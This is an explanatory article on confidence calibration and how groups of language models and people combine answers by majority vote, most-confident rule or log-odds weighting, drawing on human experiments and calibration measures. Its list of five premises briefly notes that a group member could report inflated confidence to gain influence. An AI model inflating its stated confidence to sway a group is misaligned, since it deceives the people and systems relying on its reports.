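# When confident but wrong AI agents win group decisions, and what calibration must guarantee

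## Confidence, calibration and groups of models

Groups of people often settle disagreements by deferring to whoever seems surest, and groups of large language models do too. Developers now run these models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, in teams so that several can check one answer. Whether deferring to the surest member improves the group's decisions depends on how each member's confidence relates to its accuracy. Forecasters and psychologists studied that relationship long before language models existed. In 1906, W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, urged that every weather prediction include a number showing the forecaster's confidence in it.

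Suppose three models review a hospital drug order. Two flag the dose as too high, each with 60% confidence, while the third wrongly approves the order with 95% confidence. A majority vote would stop the order, but the group would approve it if it adopted its most confident member's answer or used the standard formula for weighting votes by confidence.

This does not yet show that following the 95% was a mistake, because a reviewer that is right 19 times out of 20 when it reports 95% is still wrong once. If the two 60% figures are equally trustworthy and the three models err independently, a group that follows the more confident reviewer will do better over many orders than one that sides with the other two. For the group to be right to follow it, the 95% would at least have to match how often the third model is right when it reports 95% on orders like this one. The model's reported confidence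 would also have to vary with the case, since a model that reports 95% about everything gives the group no reason to weigh its answer more heavily in one case than in another.

### Four ways of combining models

The simplest arrangement is an ensemble whose members vote without discussion. Several models answer the same question separately, or one model answers it several times, and a fixed rule combines the answers into one. The rule may ignore confidence or use it. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a system in which Chen and colleagues compared equal votes, votes weighted by raw confidence, and votes weighted by corrected confidence.

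In peer debate, members see one another's answers or reasons and may revise their own, usually over several rounds. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) contrasts debate, where each round builds on the one before, with an ensemble, where members answer in parallel. A debate that ends in a vote also pools its members' answers as an ensemble does, and *Debate or Vote* (2025) separates this pooling from the communication between members.

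In judged debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a separate judge, human or model, picks one. The debaters don't vote, so their confidence affects the decision only by influencing the judge.

In a panel of AI judges, several models grade the same piece of someone else's work, such as an essay, program or drug order, and a rule, often a majority vote, combines their verdicts. The three drug reviewers form a small panel. Verga and colleagues proposed a panel of AI judges in 2024, and *JuryProbe* (2026) describes the appeal as replacing one expensive judge with several small, dissimilar models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) is one of several later works that examine how many separate opinions such a panel really contains.

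### Where a confidence number comes from

Confidence here means a member's stated or measured probability that its own answer is right. The most direct way to get this probability from a model is to ask for it. The reply may be a phrase ("I'm not sure") or a number, and the wording of the request is part of the measurement. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use a prompt that asks for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, have the model give its answer a rating from 0 to 10, which they divide by ten. Asking requires only the text of the reply, which is often all that a deployed system gives its users.

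A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B can serve directly as the confidence in answer B. A longer answer requires combining the probabilities of its tokens. Kim and Kang take the geometric mean so that an answer is not penalized for its length. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Another method, P(True), shows the model its own finished answer and uses the probability the model assigns to the word "True" as the confidence.

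A token probability is the probability that a model will produce certain words, which need not equal the probability that those words are correct. It also depends on the text before the answer, as Kim and Kang stress, so the same answer can score differently after a bare question than after a prompt that asks for a guess and its probability.

Repeated sampling estimates a model's confidence without access to its internals. The user asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its output, and takes the share of the most common answer as the confidence. If seven of the ten replies are "5 mg", the confidence is 70%. This takes ten runs instead of one. In free text, the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Paris" and "It's Paris", so Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, recommend measuring uncertainty over meanings. A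 method called semantic entropy does this by grouping equivalent replies before measuring their spread. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point to a parallel theory in psychology, in which a person's sense of certainty comes from how consistently the same answer comes to mind.

These methods can disagree about a single answer. The third drug reviewer might state 95% confidence, give the token "approve" a probability of 0.7, and approve the order in only six of ten runs. The definition of confidence doesn't determine which figure the group should use, so the group has to check each kind of figure against known right answers.

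Researchers mostly measure people's confidence by asking them for it. *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), describes a common format with two options, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. The person picks one and then gives a probability between 50% and 100% that the choice is right. The scale starts at 50% because anyone who thought the chosen option less likely than that should have chosen the other. With k options the minimum is 1/k, and with an open question it is zero. So the same number can reflect very different states of knowledge. A probability of 50% is a pure guess on the two-option scale but a fairly bold claim on an open question about a chemical dose.

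### Calibration and overconfidence

A member is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence c, a share c is right. A member that reports 80% confidence in each of a hundred answers should get about eighty right. If it gets only seventy right, it is overconfident, and if it gets ninety-five right, it is underconfident. These terms compare reported confidence with accuracy, regardless of tone. A curt, unhedged model that is right 99% of the time when it reports 95% confidence is underconfident.

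Calibration is defined over many judgments, so a single error is weak evidence of miscalibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues note that one false statement does not invalidate a probability of 70%. They contrast this with a judge who assigns 70% to each of 10,000 independent statements, only 25 of which are true. That judge's probabilities are clearly wrong. Similarly, one bad drug order is not enough to tell whether the third reviewer is overconfident.

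Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses many answers into one figure. The analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds in each bin the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) sets out the formula:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the m-th bin, |Bₘ| is the number of answers in it, and n is the total number of answers. For each bin, acc is the share of answers that are right and conf is their average confidence. If a model gives five answers at 90% confidence, of which four are right, and five at 60%, of which two are right, its ECE is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15. Because the formula drops the sign of each gap, ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

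The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives half of its answers with 81% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives the other half with 89% confidence and gets them all right. In a single bin from 80% to 90%, average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 85% raises the ECE to 0.11, even though the answers haven't changed.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, does not use bins. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. The average for the ten answers above is 0.225. The third drug reviewer's error scores 0.95², or about 0.90, while each of the doubters scores 0.16. Overstating confidence makes the expected score worse. For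 an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.21 if the model reports 70% and about 0.27 if it reports 95%.

*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes Allan Murphy's decomposition of the score into three terms. The first grows as overall accuracy approaches 50%, where outcomes are hardest to predict. The second is the squared calibration gap. The third is subtracted, so it improves the score when accuracy at different confidence levels differs from the overall average. For the ten answers, the terms are 0.24 + 0.025 − 0.04 = 0.225.

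### Discrimination

That subtracted term reflects discrimination, which calibration does not measure: how well confidence ranks a member's right answers above its wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Six of the ten answers are right and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the same confidence in 10 and the lower in 2, so AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would ruin the model's calibration without changing its AUROC.

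Three invented models, each right on 60% of its answers, show how much these measures can differ. The first is the model above. The second always reports 60% confidence. The third, which follows an example from Fleming and Lau, reports 90% whenever it is right and 80% whenever it is wrong.

| Reported confidence | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
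| 90% on five answers (four right), 60% on five (two right) | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% on right answers, 80% on wrong ones | 0.38 | 0.262 | 1 |

A different model comes out best on each measure. The model that always reports 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no use for deciding when to listen to it. Lin and colleagues make this point about any constant confidence. The last model is badly calibrated, but anyone who had learned what its confidence levels mean could always tell its errors from its successes. A group that took its 80% at face value would trust it on the answers it always gets wrong. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives an extreme example, a respondent who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one.

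AUROC also tends to rise when the questions get easier. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who guesses blindly between two options and cannot tell the right guesses from the wrong ones, because the right ones are luck. Two models may therefore differ in AUROC merely because one knows the subject better. For two-option tasks, psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d′, which estimates how much information about the question an ideal respondent would have needed to produce the observed confidence ratings. They then divide this by the information the answers reveal. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the available information did not reach the ratings. The correction matters for comparing self-knowledge between models, but the uncorrected AUROC is more relevant to a group deciding whom to follow, whatever causes the differences.

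### Calibration belongs to a set of questions

A model is calibrated only relative to a particular set of cases. Suppose a reviewer model reports 80% confidence on each of 300 drug orders and is right on 240, so it is perfectly calibrated on the full set. It is right on 190 of the 200 orders for adults (95%) but only 50 of the 100 for children (50%). It is therefore underconfident about adults and badly overconfident about children, and a ward that treats only children would be wrong to read its 80% as an 80% chance of being right.

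The choice of questions can make calibration impossible. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn of "deceptive" items that most people get wrong, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. If the confidence scale starts at 50%, people who get 30% of such items right cannot report a confidence that matches their accuracy.

A consistent bias is easier to correct. If a model is right 80% of the time when it reports 95%, an engineer can fit a correction on past answers and read its 95% as 80%. Lin and colleagues note that this works only if the past answers resemble the ones to come. The correction also requires many past answers, particularly near the top of the scale. A model that is right only 85% of the time when it reports 95% has about an 18% chance of getting at least 19 out of 20 answers right, which would make it look as reliable as its reported confidence.

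A group has to choose between answers only when its members disagree, so a model's calibration on those cases matters more than its calibration over its whole record. Suppose the third reviewer approved 1,000 orders at 95% confidence, and 950 of them were safe. Over all its approvals, the reviewer is perfectly calibrated. But its colleagues objected to 60 of those orders, and 30 of the 60 were unsafe. When the group had to decide whether to follow the reviewer, it was right only half the time, despite its 95% confidence.

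## Why a group should follow its more confident members

If the three drug reviewers' confidence figures are accurate on disputed orders and their errors are independent, the group has good reason to follow the one with 95% confidence over the two with 60%. A short calculation in probability theory shows why, and several experiments have compared its predictions with the decisions of human groups.

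### Three combining rules

Take a question with two possible answers, and call them +1 and −1. Member i gives the answer yᵢ with confidence cᵢ, which lies between 50% and 100%. Majority vote ignores the confidences and adds up the answers:

group answer = sign(Σᵢ yᵢ)

The most-confident rule ignores everyone except the surest member:

group answer = yₖ, where cₖ is the highest confidence in the group

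Log-odds weighting counts every vote but gives the confident ones more weight:

group answer = sign(Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ), where wᵢ = log(cᵢ / (1 − cᵢ))

The ratio c / (1 − c) is the odds that the member is right, such as 19 to 1 at 95%. With natural logarithms, a vote at 50% has a weight of 0, a vote at 60% has 0.41, and a vote at 95% has 2.94. The two doubting reviewers have a combined weight of 0.81, so the third outweighs them and would outweigh up to seven such doubters.

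On this order, the most-confident rule gives the same result as log-odds weighting. If the two doubters had each been 85% confident, their combined weight of 3.47 would have stopped the order, but the most-confident rule would still have approved it. In a group of two, the rules never conflict because the more confident member also has the larger weight.

### Deriving the weights from Bayes' rule

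Bayes' rule updates the odds of a claim by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose the order is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before anyone reviews it, so the odds start at 1. A calibrated reviewer then approves it with 95% confidence. Hearing only this, we should put the odds that the order is safe at 19 to 1, so the likelihood ratio of the vote must be 19. (This requires the reviewer to be calibrated on each answer separately: its approvals at 95% and its objections at 95% must both be right 95% of the time.)

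When several members vote, we can multiply their likelihood ratios if the members are independent. Independence here means that, for someone who already knew the right answer, one member's vote and confidence would give no further information about another's. The odds in favor of the answer +1 are then

Πᵢ (cᵢ / (1 − cᵢ))^yᵢ

where the exponent −1 turns an opposing vote into a division. For the drug order this gives 19 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 8.4, or an 89% chance that the order is safe. Taking the logarithm turns the product into the sum Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ, which is positive exactly when the odds are above 1. So log-odds weighting always picks the more probable answer. It also gives the group a confidence of its own:

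group confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−|Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ|))

In *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021) describe three students judging whether a suspect is guilty. One votes for innocence with 76% confidence, and two vote for guilt with 51% confidence each. The vote for innocence gets a weight of 1.15 and each vote for guilt gets 0.04, which leaves a net weight of 1.07 for innocence and a group confidence of 75%. The two votes for guilt are barely better than chance, so together they lower the first student's 76% by about one point. A majority vote would convict, with a 25% chance of being right.

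The starting odds matter more than this example suggests. Suppose that 80% of drug orders are safe and that each reviewer has already allowed for this in its confidence. Adding up the log-odds would then count the 80% three times. The third reviewer's approval raised the odds of safety from 4 to 1 up to 19 to 1, multiplying them by 4.75. Each doubter lowered them from 4 to 1 down to 2 to 3, dividing them by 6. The correct odds are 4 × 4.75 / (6 × 6) = 0.53, or a 35% chance that the order is safe, so the group should stop it. Berend and Kontorovich (2013) point out in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* that anyone with past data can easily estimate how common each answer is, so they regard independence as the only truly restrictive assumption.

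Several people discovered this result. Economists usually credit Nitzan and Paroush, who asked in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) how people with the same goal but different abilities should combine their judgments, as when three department heads run a firm. In *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (1983), Grofman, Owen and Feld present the rule as a corollary of Bayes' theorem. They credit an unpublished 1979 proof by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley and note that engineers had the theorem earlier, including in a 1961 dissertation on making digital circuits reliable.

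In all these works, a member's weight depends on how often that member is right. It stays the same from question to question and, as Grofman and colleagues stress, from group to group. Weighting by confidence lets the weight change with each answer. The derivation is the same, but the group now relies on the confidence its members report rather than on their track records.

### Why the group should match or beat its best member

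Berend and Kontorovich give a short proof that no other rule is more accurate. For any set of votes, log-odds weighting picks whichever answer, +1 or −1, is more likely to be right. Any other rule picks either the same answer or the less likely one, so it cannot be right more often on average. Since always following the best member is one such rule, the group is on average at least as accurate as its best member if the weights are correct and the members are independent.

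A group is often more accurate when it follows its more confident members. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider five independent voters, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. Following one of the two best voters gives 90% accuracy, while a simple majority vote gives 87.7%. Weighting each vote by the log-odds that the voter is right gives 92.7%. Under this weighting, the two strong voters decide the outcome when they agree. When they disagree, their votes cancel and the majority of the three weak voters decides.

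Sometimes a group can do no better than its best member. With voters who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, log-odds weighting gives the third more weight than the other two combined, so the group always follows the third. If the first voter improves to 65%, the first two together outweigh the third, and the rule becomes a majority vote with an accuracy of about 72%.

A group gains further when its members' confidence varies between questions. For example, calibrated, independent members who each report 90% confidence on a random half of the questions and 60% on the other half are each right 75% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of groups of two and three such members, with a coin toss to settle ties.

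| Rule | Two members | Three members |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member alone | 75% | 75% |
| Majority vote | 75% | 84.4% |
| Most-confident rule | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Log-odds weighting | 82.5% | 88.4% |

A pair that shares only its votes gains nothing, because it has no way to choose when its members disagree. If it also shares confidence, it gains 7.5 points, because at least one member is 90% confident on three questions out of four. Under these conditions, the most-confident rule can't do worse than the best member. Its accuracy equals the average of the highest confidence on each question, which is at least as high as any one member's average confidence. But the rule ignores the other votes, which lowers accuracy by about two points in the group of three.

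### Pairs who talked

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, tested whether pairs of people make this gain. Participants watched two very brief displays, each with six striped patches in a circle. One patch in one display had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and participants had to say which display it was in. Each partner first chose alone, and then the two compared choices. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer. The experimenters then told them the correct answer.

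The researchers measured sensitivity, which is how sharply choices changed as the contrast difference grew. In the first experiment, with 15 pairs whose members had similar eyesight, joint decisions were more sensitive than the better partner's own (p < 0.001). The gain fitted a model in which partners tell each other how confident they are on each trial. The model predicts a joint sensitivity of (s₁ + s₂) / √2, where s₁ and s₂ are the partners' own sensitivities. For two equally good observers, that is 41% above either one alone.

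In the third experiment, 14 new pairs could see each other's choices but could not communicate in any other way. When they disagreed, the computer picked one partner at random to make the joint decision, and both partners then learned the right answer. These pairs did no better than their better member (p = 0.85), even though the feedback allowed them to learn over time which of them was more reliable. In the fourth experiment, 11 pairs could talk but never learned whether they had been right. They again did better than their better member (p = 0.02), by an amount statistically indistinguishable from the model's prediction.

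These results fit the theory closely. Knowing who was better on average let a pair do about as well as its better member, and doing better than that required information about the particular trial. However, the evidence that this information was confidence is indirect. Bahrami and colleagues inferred confidence from their model instead of asking participants to report it. Their third experiment also stopped partners from talking at all, which kept them from sharing not only confidence but also other information, such as descriptions of what they had seen.

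### Pairs who never met

Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, used people's confidence to choose between their answers, without any contact between them. In his first study, 40 students did nearly the same visual task alone, 256 times each, and rated their confidence each time from 50% to 100%. One student answered 50% throughout, so Koriat dropped her and the person he had matched with her. He arranged the other 38 into 19 pairs of similar accuracy and rescaled the ratings so that everyone had the same average and spread. On each trial, he then took the answer of the more confident partner.

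The more confident answers were right 69.9% of the time, against 67.8% for the better partner. The improvement appeared in 18 of the 19 pairs. Adding a third person and again taking the most confident answer raised accuracy to 71.9%. The same pattern appeared without the rescaling.

In the second study, which tested general knowledge, sixty students judged which of two European countries had the larger area or the larger population, with 90 pairs for each task. The most-confident rule was right on 81.4% of the area questions, compared with 78.4% for the better partner, and on 82.0% of the population questions, compared with 79.7%. In both studies, Koriat found that the gain grew as the partners' answers became more independent, as the theory predicts.

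These gains are only two or three points because, when partners disagreed, the more confident one was only modestly more likely to be right. In the first study, partners disagreed on about 99 of the 256 trials. Koriat's percentages imply that the more confident partner was right in about 56% of those cases, and in slightly over 60% of the disagreements about countries. A rule that is right in 56% of disagreements is useful over hundreds of trials, but it gives weak grounds for trusting the more confident partner in any single disagreement.

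Koriat's conditions also favored this rule. He matched partners on accuracy, put their confidence ratings on a common scale, and, in these two studies, chose questions typical of their subject. The same rule reduced accuracy on questions selected because most people get them wrong.

Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, compared Koriat's rule with real conversations. In 14 of their 29 pairs, the partners could see only each other's choices and confidence ratings before the joint decision, while in the other 15 they could also talk. They found no significant difference between the two conditions. With so few pairs they could have missed a modest difference, but the result supports the view that confidence accounted for much of the benefit of talking in Bahrami's experiments. Following the more confident partner worked as well as letting the pair decide together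 when the partners were about equally sensitive, but worse when they were not.

### Groups of three against the formula

Pairs cannot show whether people weigh votes as the formula prescribes, because in a pair the formula simply gives the more confident member's answer. Meyen and colleagues therefore studied seven groups of three students, each of which made 12 decisions. Every student saw a rapid sequence of 11 to 13 red and blue disks and had to judge whether it came from a fair coin or from one that gave red 60% of the time. In each trial, the three students saw different sequences from the same coin, so their evidence was independent. Earlier research had shown that people's confidence is well calibrated on this task. The students first answered and rated their confidence alone, then discussed the case and gave a joint answer and confidence rating.

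A decision counted as correct if it was the one that all the disks together favored. By this standard, the real groups were right 76.2% of the time, as was log-odds weighting applied to the students' private answers. Majority vote was right 66.7% of the time, a difference of eight decisions out of only 84. Whether the real groups' advantage over majority vote is statistically significant depends on the test, since one gives p = 0.016 and the other p = 0.084.

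The matching percentages don't prove that the groups were adding up log-odds. Meyen and colleagues used four combinations of sequences, and in all four the student with the strongest evidence had the right answer, so a group that simply followed its most confident member would also have done well. Two other observations suggest that the groups did something closer to weighing each member's judgment. Their joint confidence correlated with the confidence calculated from the formula (0.83), and a majority sometimes overruled the most confident student.

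Majorities did so more readily than they would under the formula. To estimate how much the groups evened out the weights, Meyen and colleagues raised each weight to a power β, where β = 1 gives the formula and β = 0 gives a majority vote. The average β was 0.67, which makes a vote at 95% count for about four votes at 60%, compared with about seven under the formula. With so little data, however, a version with β fixed at 1 fitted the results about equally well.

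The groups were also less confident than they should have been. The researchers multiplied the weighted total by a factor γ before turning it into a confidence, and estimated γ to be 0.53. With both adjustments, the three students in the example would report about 61% confidence as a group in the suspect's innocence, instead of the 75% the formula gives.

Log-odds weighting can also help language models. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) combined nine small models on 1,560 questions. They estimated each model's reliability from how the models' answers agreed, without using an answer key or asking the models how confident they were. They kept the estimates between 2% and 98% so that no model could get an infinite weight. The group was right on 76.9% of the questions, 2.0 points above its best member. Most of the improvement over a plain majority vote came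 from taking account of how each model spread its probability over the possible answers, which added 8.4 points. Weighting the models added another 5.5. These figures put the plain majority at about 63%, far below the best single model.

### Five premises

The argument for following confidence rests on five premises. The human experiments satisfied most of them by design.

1. Confidence means the same from each member. Two members who both report 80% should be equally likely to be right. Perfect calibration is not necessary for a good decision. If every member's log-odds are twice what they should be, the total doubles too, and the group picks the same answer with too much confidence. The decision suffers when one member exaggerates more than the others. The premise can also fail when members differ in ability: in another of Bahrami's experiments, pairs with very unequal sensitivity lost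 their advantage.

2. Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If three members report 70% on every question, log-odds weighting gives the same answers as a majority vote. If they are surer when they are wrong, as Koriat's participants were on misleading questions, a majority vote would be better.

3. Errors are not shared. Three copies of one model that always give the same answer at 70% have a combined log-odds confidence of 93%, but they are still right only 70% of the time. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, who study how to choose models for an ensemble, report that the errors of real language models are strongly correlated. Grofman and colleagues show how little copying it takes to do damage. Suppose everyone in a large group follows one leader 20% of the time and otherwise judges alone, and that the leader and the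 independent judgments are each right 60% of the time. When the leader is wrong, only 48% of the group votes correctly, so the majority is right only as often as the leader. Sharing evidence can cause the same trouble without any copying. Meyen and colleagues describe three jurors who all know the same two incriminating facts, while each also knows a different fact that points to innocence. Each juror leans toward guilt, and the formula adds up their confidence and convicts, although the jury as a whole has three facts for innocence and two for guilt.

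4. The group acts on confidence. Koriat applied his rule by computer, but a real group may give everyone an equal say or respond to something else, such as status or fluency. Meyen's groups seem to have gone part of the way toward equal votes even on a task where the formula was right.

5. Confidence stays honest when it brings influence. A member who believes 80% and reports 99% more than triples the weight of its vote. Koriat's participants had no reason to do this, since they answered alone and he paired them up only afterwards.

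## Whether equal confidence means equal accuracy across members

The first premise, that equal confidence means equal accuracy, is most likely to fail when members differ in ability. To be calibrated, a weak member has to report lower confidence than a strong one, but it may overestimate its own ability.

### Pairs with unequal eyesight

In their second experiment, Bahrami and colleagues made partners unequal without telling them. Eleven pairs did the contrast task and talked through their disagreements, as in the first experiment. The researchers randomly varied whether visual noise appeared on one partner's display, on both or on neither. Joint decisions were more sensitive than the better partner's own when both partners had the noise (p = 0.03) and when neither did (p = 0.007). When only one partner had it, the pair showed no reliable advantage over its better member (p = 0.54).

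The confidence-sharing model predicts this. It gives a joint sensitivity of (s₁ + s₂) / √2, so if s₁ is the larger sensitivity, a pair does worse than its better member when

(s₁ + s₂) / √2 < s₁, that is, when s₂ / s₁ < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41

According to this formula, a pair is 6% more sensitive than its better member when the weaker partner has half the better one's sensitivity, and 15% less sensitive when the weaker partner has a fifth. The real pairs behaved similarly. In most cases where the weaker partner had less than 40% of the other's sensitivity, the pair did worse than its better member. On the straight line the researchers fitted to all their results, the pair matches its better member at a sensitivity ratio of about 0.43.

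This does not contradict the proof that log-odds weighting is on average at least as accurate as following the best member, because the proof assumes correct weights and the weaker partner's weight in the model is incorrect. The following calculation shows how large the error is. It is derived from the model, and Bahrami and colleagues did not report it.

Suppose the target is equally likely to be in either display and the contrast difference is always the same size. Each partner forms an impression z, measured in units of that partner's own noise, with positive values favoring the second display. On average, z equals the partner's sensitivity s when the target is in the second display and −s when it is in the first. A partner who decides by the sign of z is right with probability Φ(s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Partners with sensitivities of 1 and 0.2 are therefore right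 84.1% and 57.9% of the time on their own.

The model's formula follows if the partners add their impressions and choose by the sign of the total. When the target is in the second display, the total averages 1.2 with a standard deviation of √2, so the pair is right with probability Φ(1.2 / √2), or 80.2%. In a pair, the total always has the same sign as the stronger impression. If both partners state a confidence of Φ(|z|), which depends only on the strength of the impression, the partner with the stronger impression is also the more confident, so adding impressions gives the same answer as the most-confident rule.

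Stated this way, the weaker partner's confidence averages about 75%, but that partner is right only 57.9% of the time. An impression of strength 1 leads either partner to state 84%. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is right are exp(2s|z|) to 1, so at that strength the stronger partner should have stated 88% and the weaker one 60%. A pair that adds the correct log-odds, 2sz for each partner, is right 84.6% of the time.

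| Who decides | Share right |
|---|---|
| Weaker partner alone | 57.9% |
| Stronger partner alone | 84.1% |
| Pair using stated confidence | 80.2% |
| Pair using correct log-odds | 84.6% |

So the pair loses four points because it relies on confidence that is not calibrated on the questions asked, not because the weaker partner's evidence is harmful in itself. Φ(|z|) would be the correct confidence if contrast differences of every size were equally common, since a strong impression would then usually come from a large difference. The participants also had little chance to learn whose confidence to discount, because the noise moved at random from trial to trial.

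Bahrami and colleagues advise people with very different sensitivities to rely entirely on the more sensitive person. In this example, correcting the less sensitive partner's confidence would be better by only half a point.

Bang and colleagues found a higher break-even ratio when they applied the most-confident rule to the ratings of their 29 pairs. The rule beat the better partner when the weaker partner had more than about 60% of the better one's sensitivity, and lost below that. One possible reason is that real ratings carry less information than the model assumes. If they carried none, the rule would amount to picking a partner at random and would lose to the better partner at any ratio below 1.

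The pairs made better decisions than the rule when the ratio was below about 0.8. These pairs learned the right answer after every trial, and they tended to side with the partner whose confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, which a rule that only compares two ratings cannot take into account.

Bang and colleagues also tested Koriat's remedy of rescaling the ratings so that both partners have the same average and spread. It helped slightly when partners were similar and hurt slightly when they were not. A more accurate observer may have good reason to be more confident on average, and rescaling removes that useful difference along with differences in how people express confidence.

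### Doctors of unequal skill

The same pattern appears in medicine. The Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* describes a study by Ralf Kurvers and colleagues (2016) of more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by over 140 doctors. They grouped the doctors and combined their diagnoses using either a majority vote or the most-confident rule. The groups beat their best doctor only when the members were similarly accurate. When accuracy differed too much, the groups did worse than that doctor alone, whatever their size.

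The majority vote's failure shows only that doctors who differ in accuracy should not have equal votes. The failure of the most-confident rule is more informative about confidence, because that rule could not have done worse than the best doctor if the doctors had been calibrated and independent. Some doctors were probably too confident for their accuracy, although shared errors could have contributed to the failure.

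A later study of spine X-rays and MRI scans, *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (2018), also found that groups whose members differed widely in accuracy did worse than their best rater, but groups generally beat the average rater. A hospital therefore gains from pooling decisions unless it knows who its best rater is, in which case it may do better to follow that person.

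How well a doctor's confidence predicts accuracy can also depend on the setting. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (2024) compared general practitioners' diagnoses of written cases and of actors playing patients. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy for the written cases but not for the actors. A confidence correction fitted to the written cases would therefore have been little use with the actors.

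### Habits of confidence

People of equal ability can also differ in how confident they say they are. Trait confidence is a person's stable tendency to give high or low confidence ratings across different tasks. For *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026) used two reasoning tests to measure it in 1,189 people. From this group they chose 210 students with high or low trait confidence and formed 105 pairs. A third of the pairs had one student with high and one with low trait confidence.

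The pairs then took general-knowledge tests with two options per question. After adjustment for scores on the reasoning tests, members of the high-trait pairs were about 4.5 points more confident than members of the low-trait pairs. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sets of pairs. A gap of this size matters modestly in a group that weights votes by log-odds, where a vote at 72.5% confidence counts for nearly 30% more than a vote at 68%.

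Mixed pairs benefited more from talking than from seeing each other's ratings. Their accuracy rose by 4.6 points when partners saw each other's answer and confidence and then answered again separately, and by 10.3 points when they discussed the question and had to agree. Low-trait pairs gained about as much from the ratings as from discussion. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that talking pushes a confident member to engage with their partner's view.

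The evidence for this explanation is weak. Pairs of two high-trait members also gained more from discussion, so the advantage was not specific to partners with different habits. The researchers cut each test from 22 questions to 10 because the accuracy scores were unreliable, and the shorter tests were still not very reliable. Every pair also saw the ratings condition before the discussion condition, so practice could also explain the result.

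### Partners who match each other's confidence

Over repeated trials, partners' confidence ratings often become more alike without anyone asking them to, which psychologists call confidence matching. In an experiment led by Bang and described by Blanchard and colleagues, partners saw each other's answers and ratings, and a computer adopted the more confident answer. Their ratings were more similar than those of people working alone, particularly when they received feedback. Matching brought larger gains when partners had similar ability than when they did not.

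If two equally accurate partners average 60% and 90% confidence, the second wins nearly every disagreement, even when the first has unusually strong evidence. Matching their average confidence makes the outcome depend more on the evidence in each case. But if one partner is more accurate, matching hides the difference. In the extreme case, a partner who is right 90% of the time and one who is right 60% of the time might both report 75% confidence on every question. The pair would then have to toss a coin whenever they disagreed. If their errors were independent, the pair would be right 75% of the time, compared with 90% for the better partner alone.

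Friedemann, Bang and Yeung (2025), in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, measured how far a partner can shift a person's confidence. Their two experiments, with 29 and 59 participants, used computer-generated partners. All the partners were right about 80% of the time, but some averaged 67% confidence and others 92%. Each participant worked with one partner of each kind and was about equally accurate with both.

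In a task where the more confident answer became the joint answer, participants reported about 7.5 points more confidence with the overconfident partner. In a task with no joint decision or feedback, the increase was 4.5 points in the first experiment and 5.7 in the second. These effects of the partner's style were about as large as the gap between participants' confidence in their right and wrong answers, which was only about five points.

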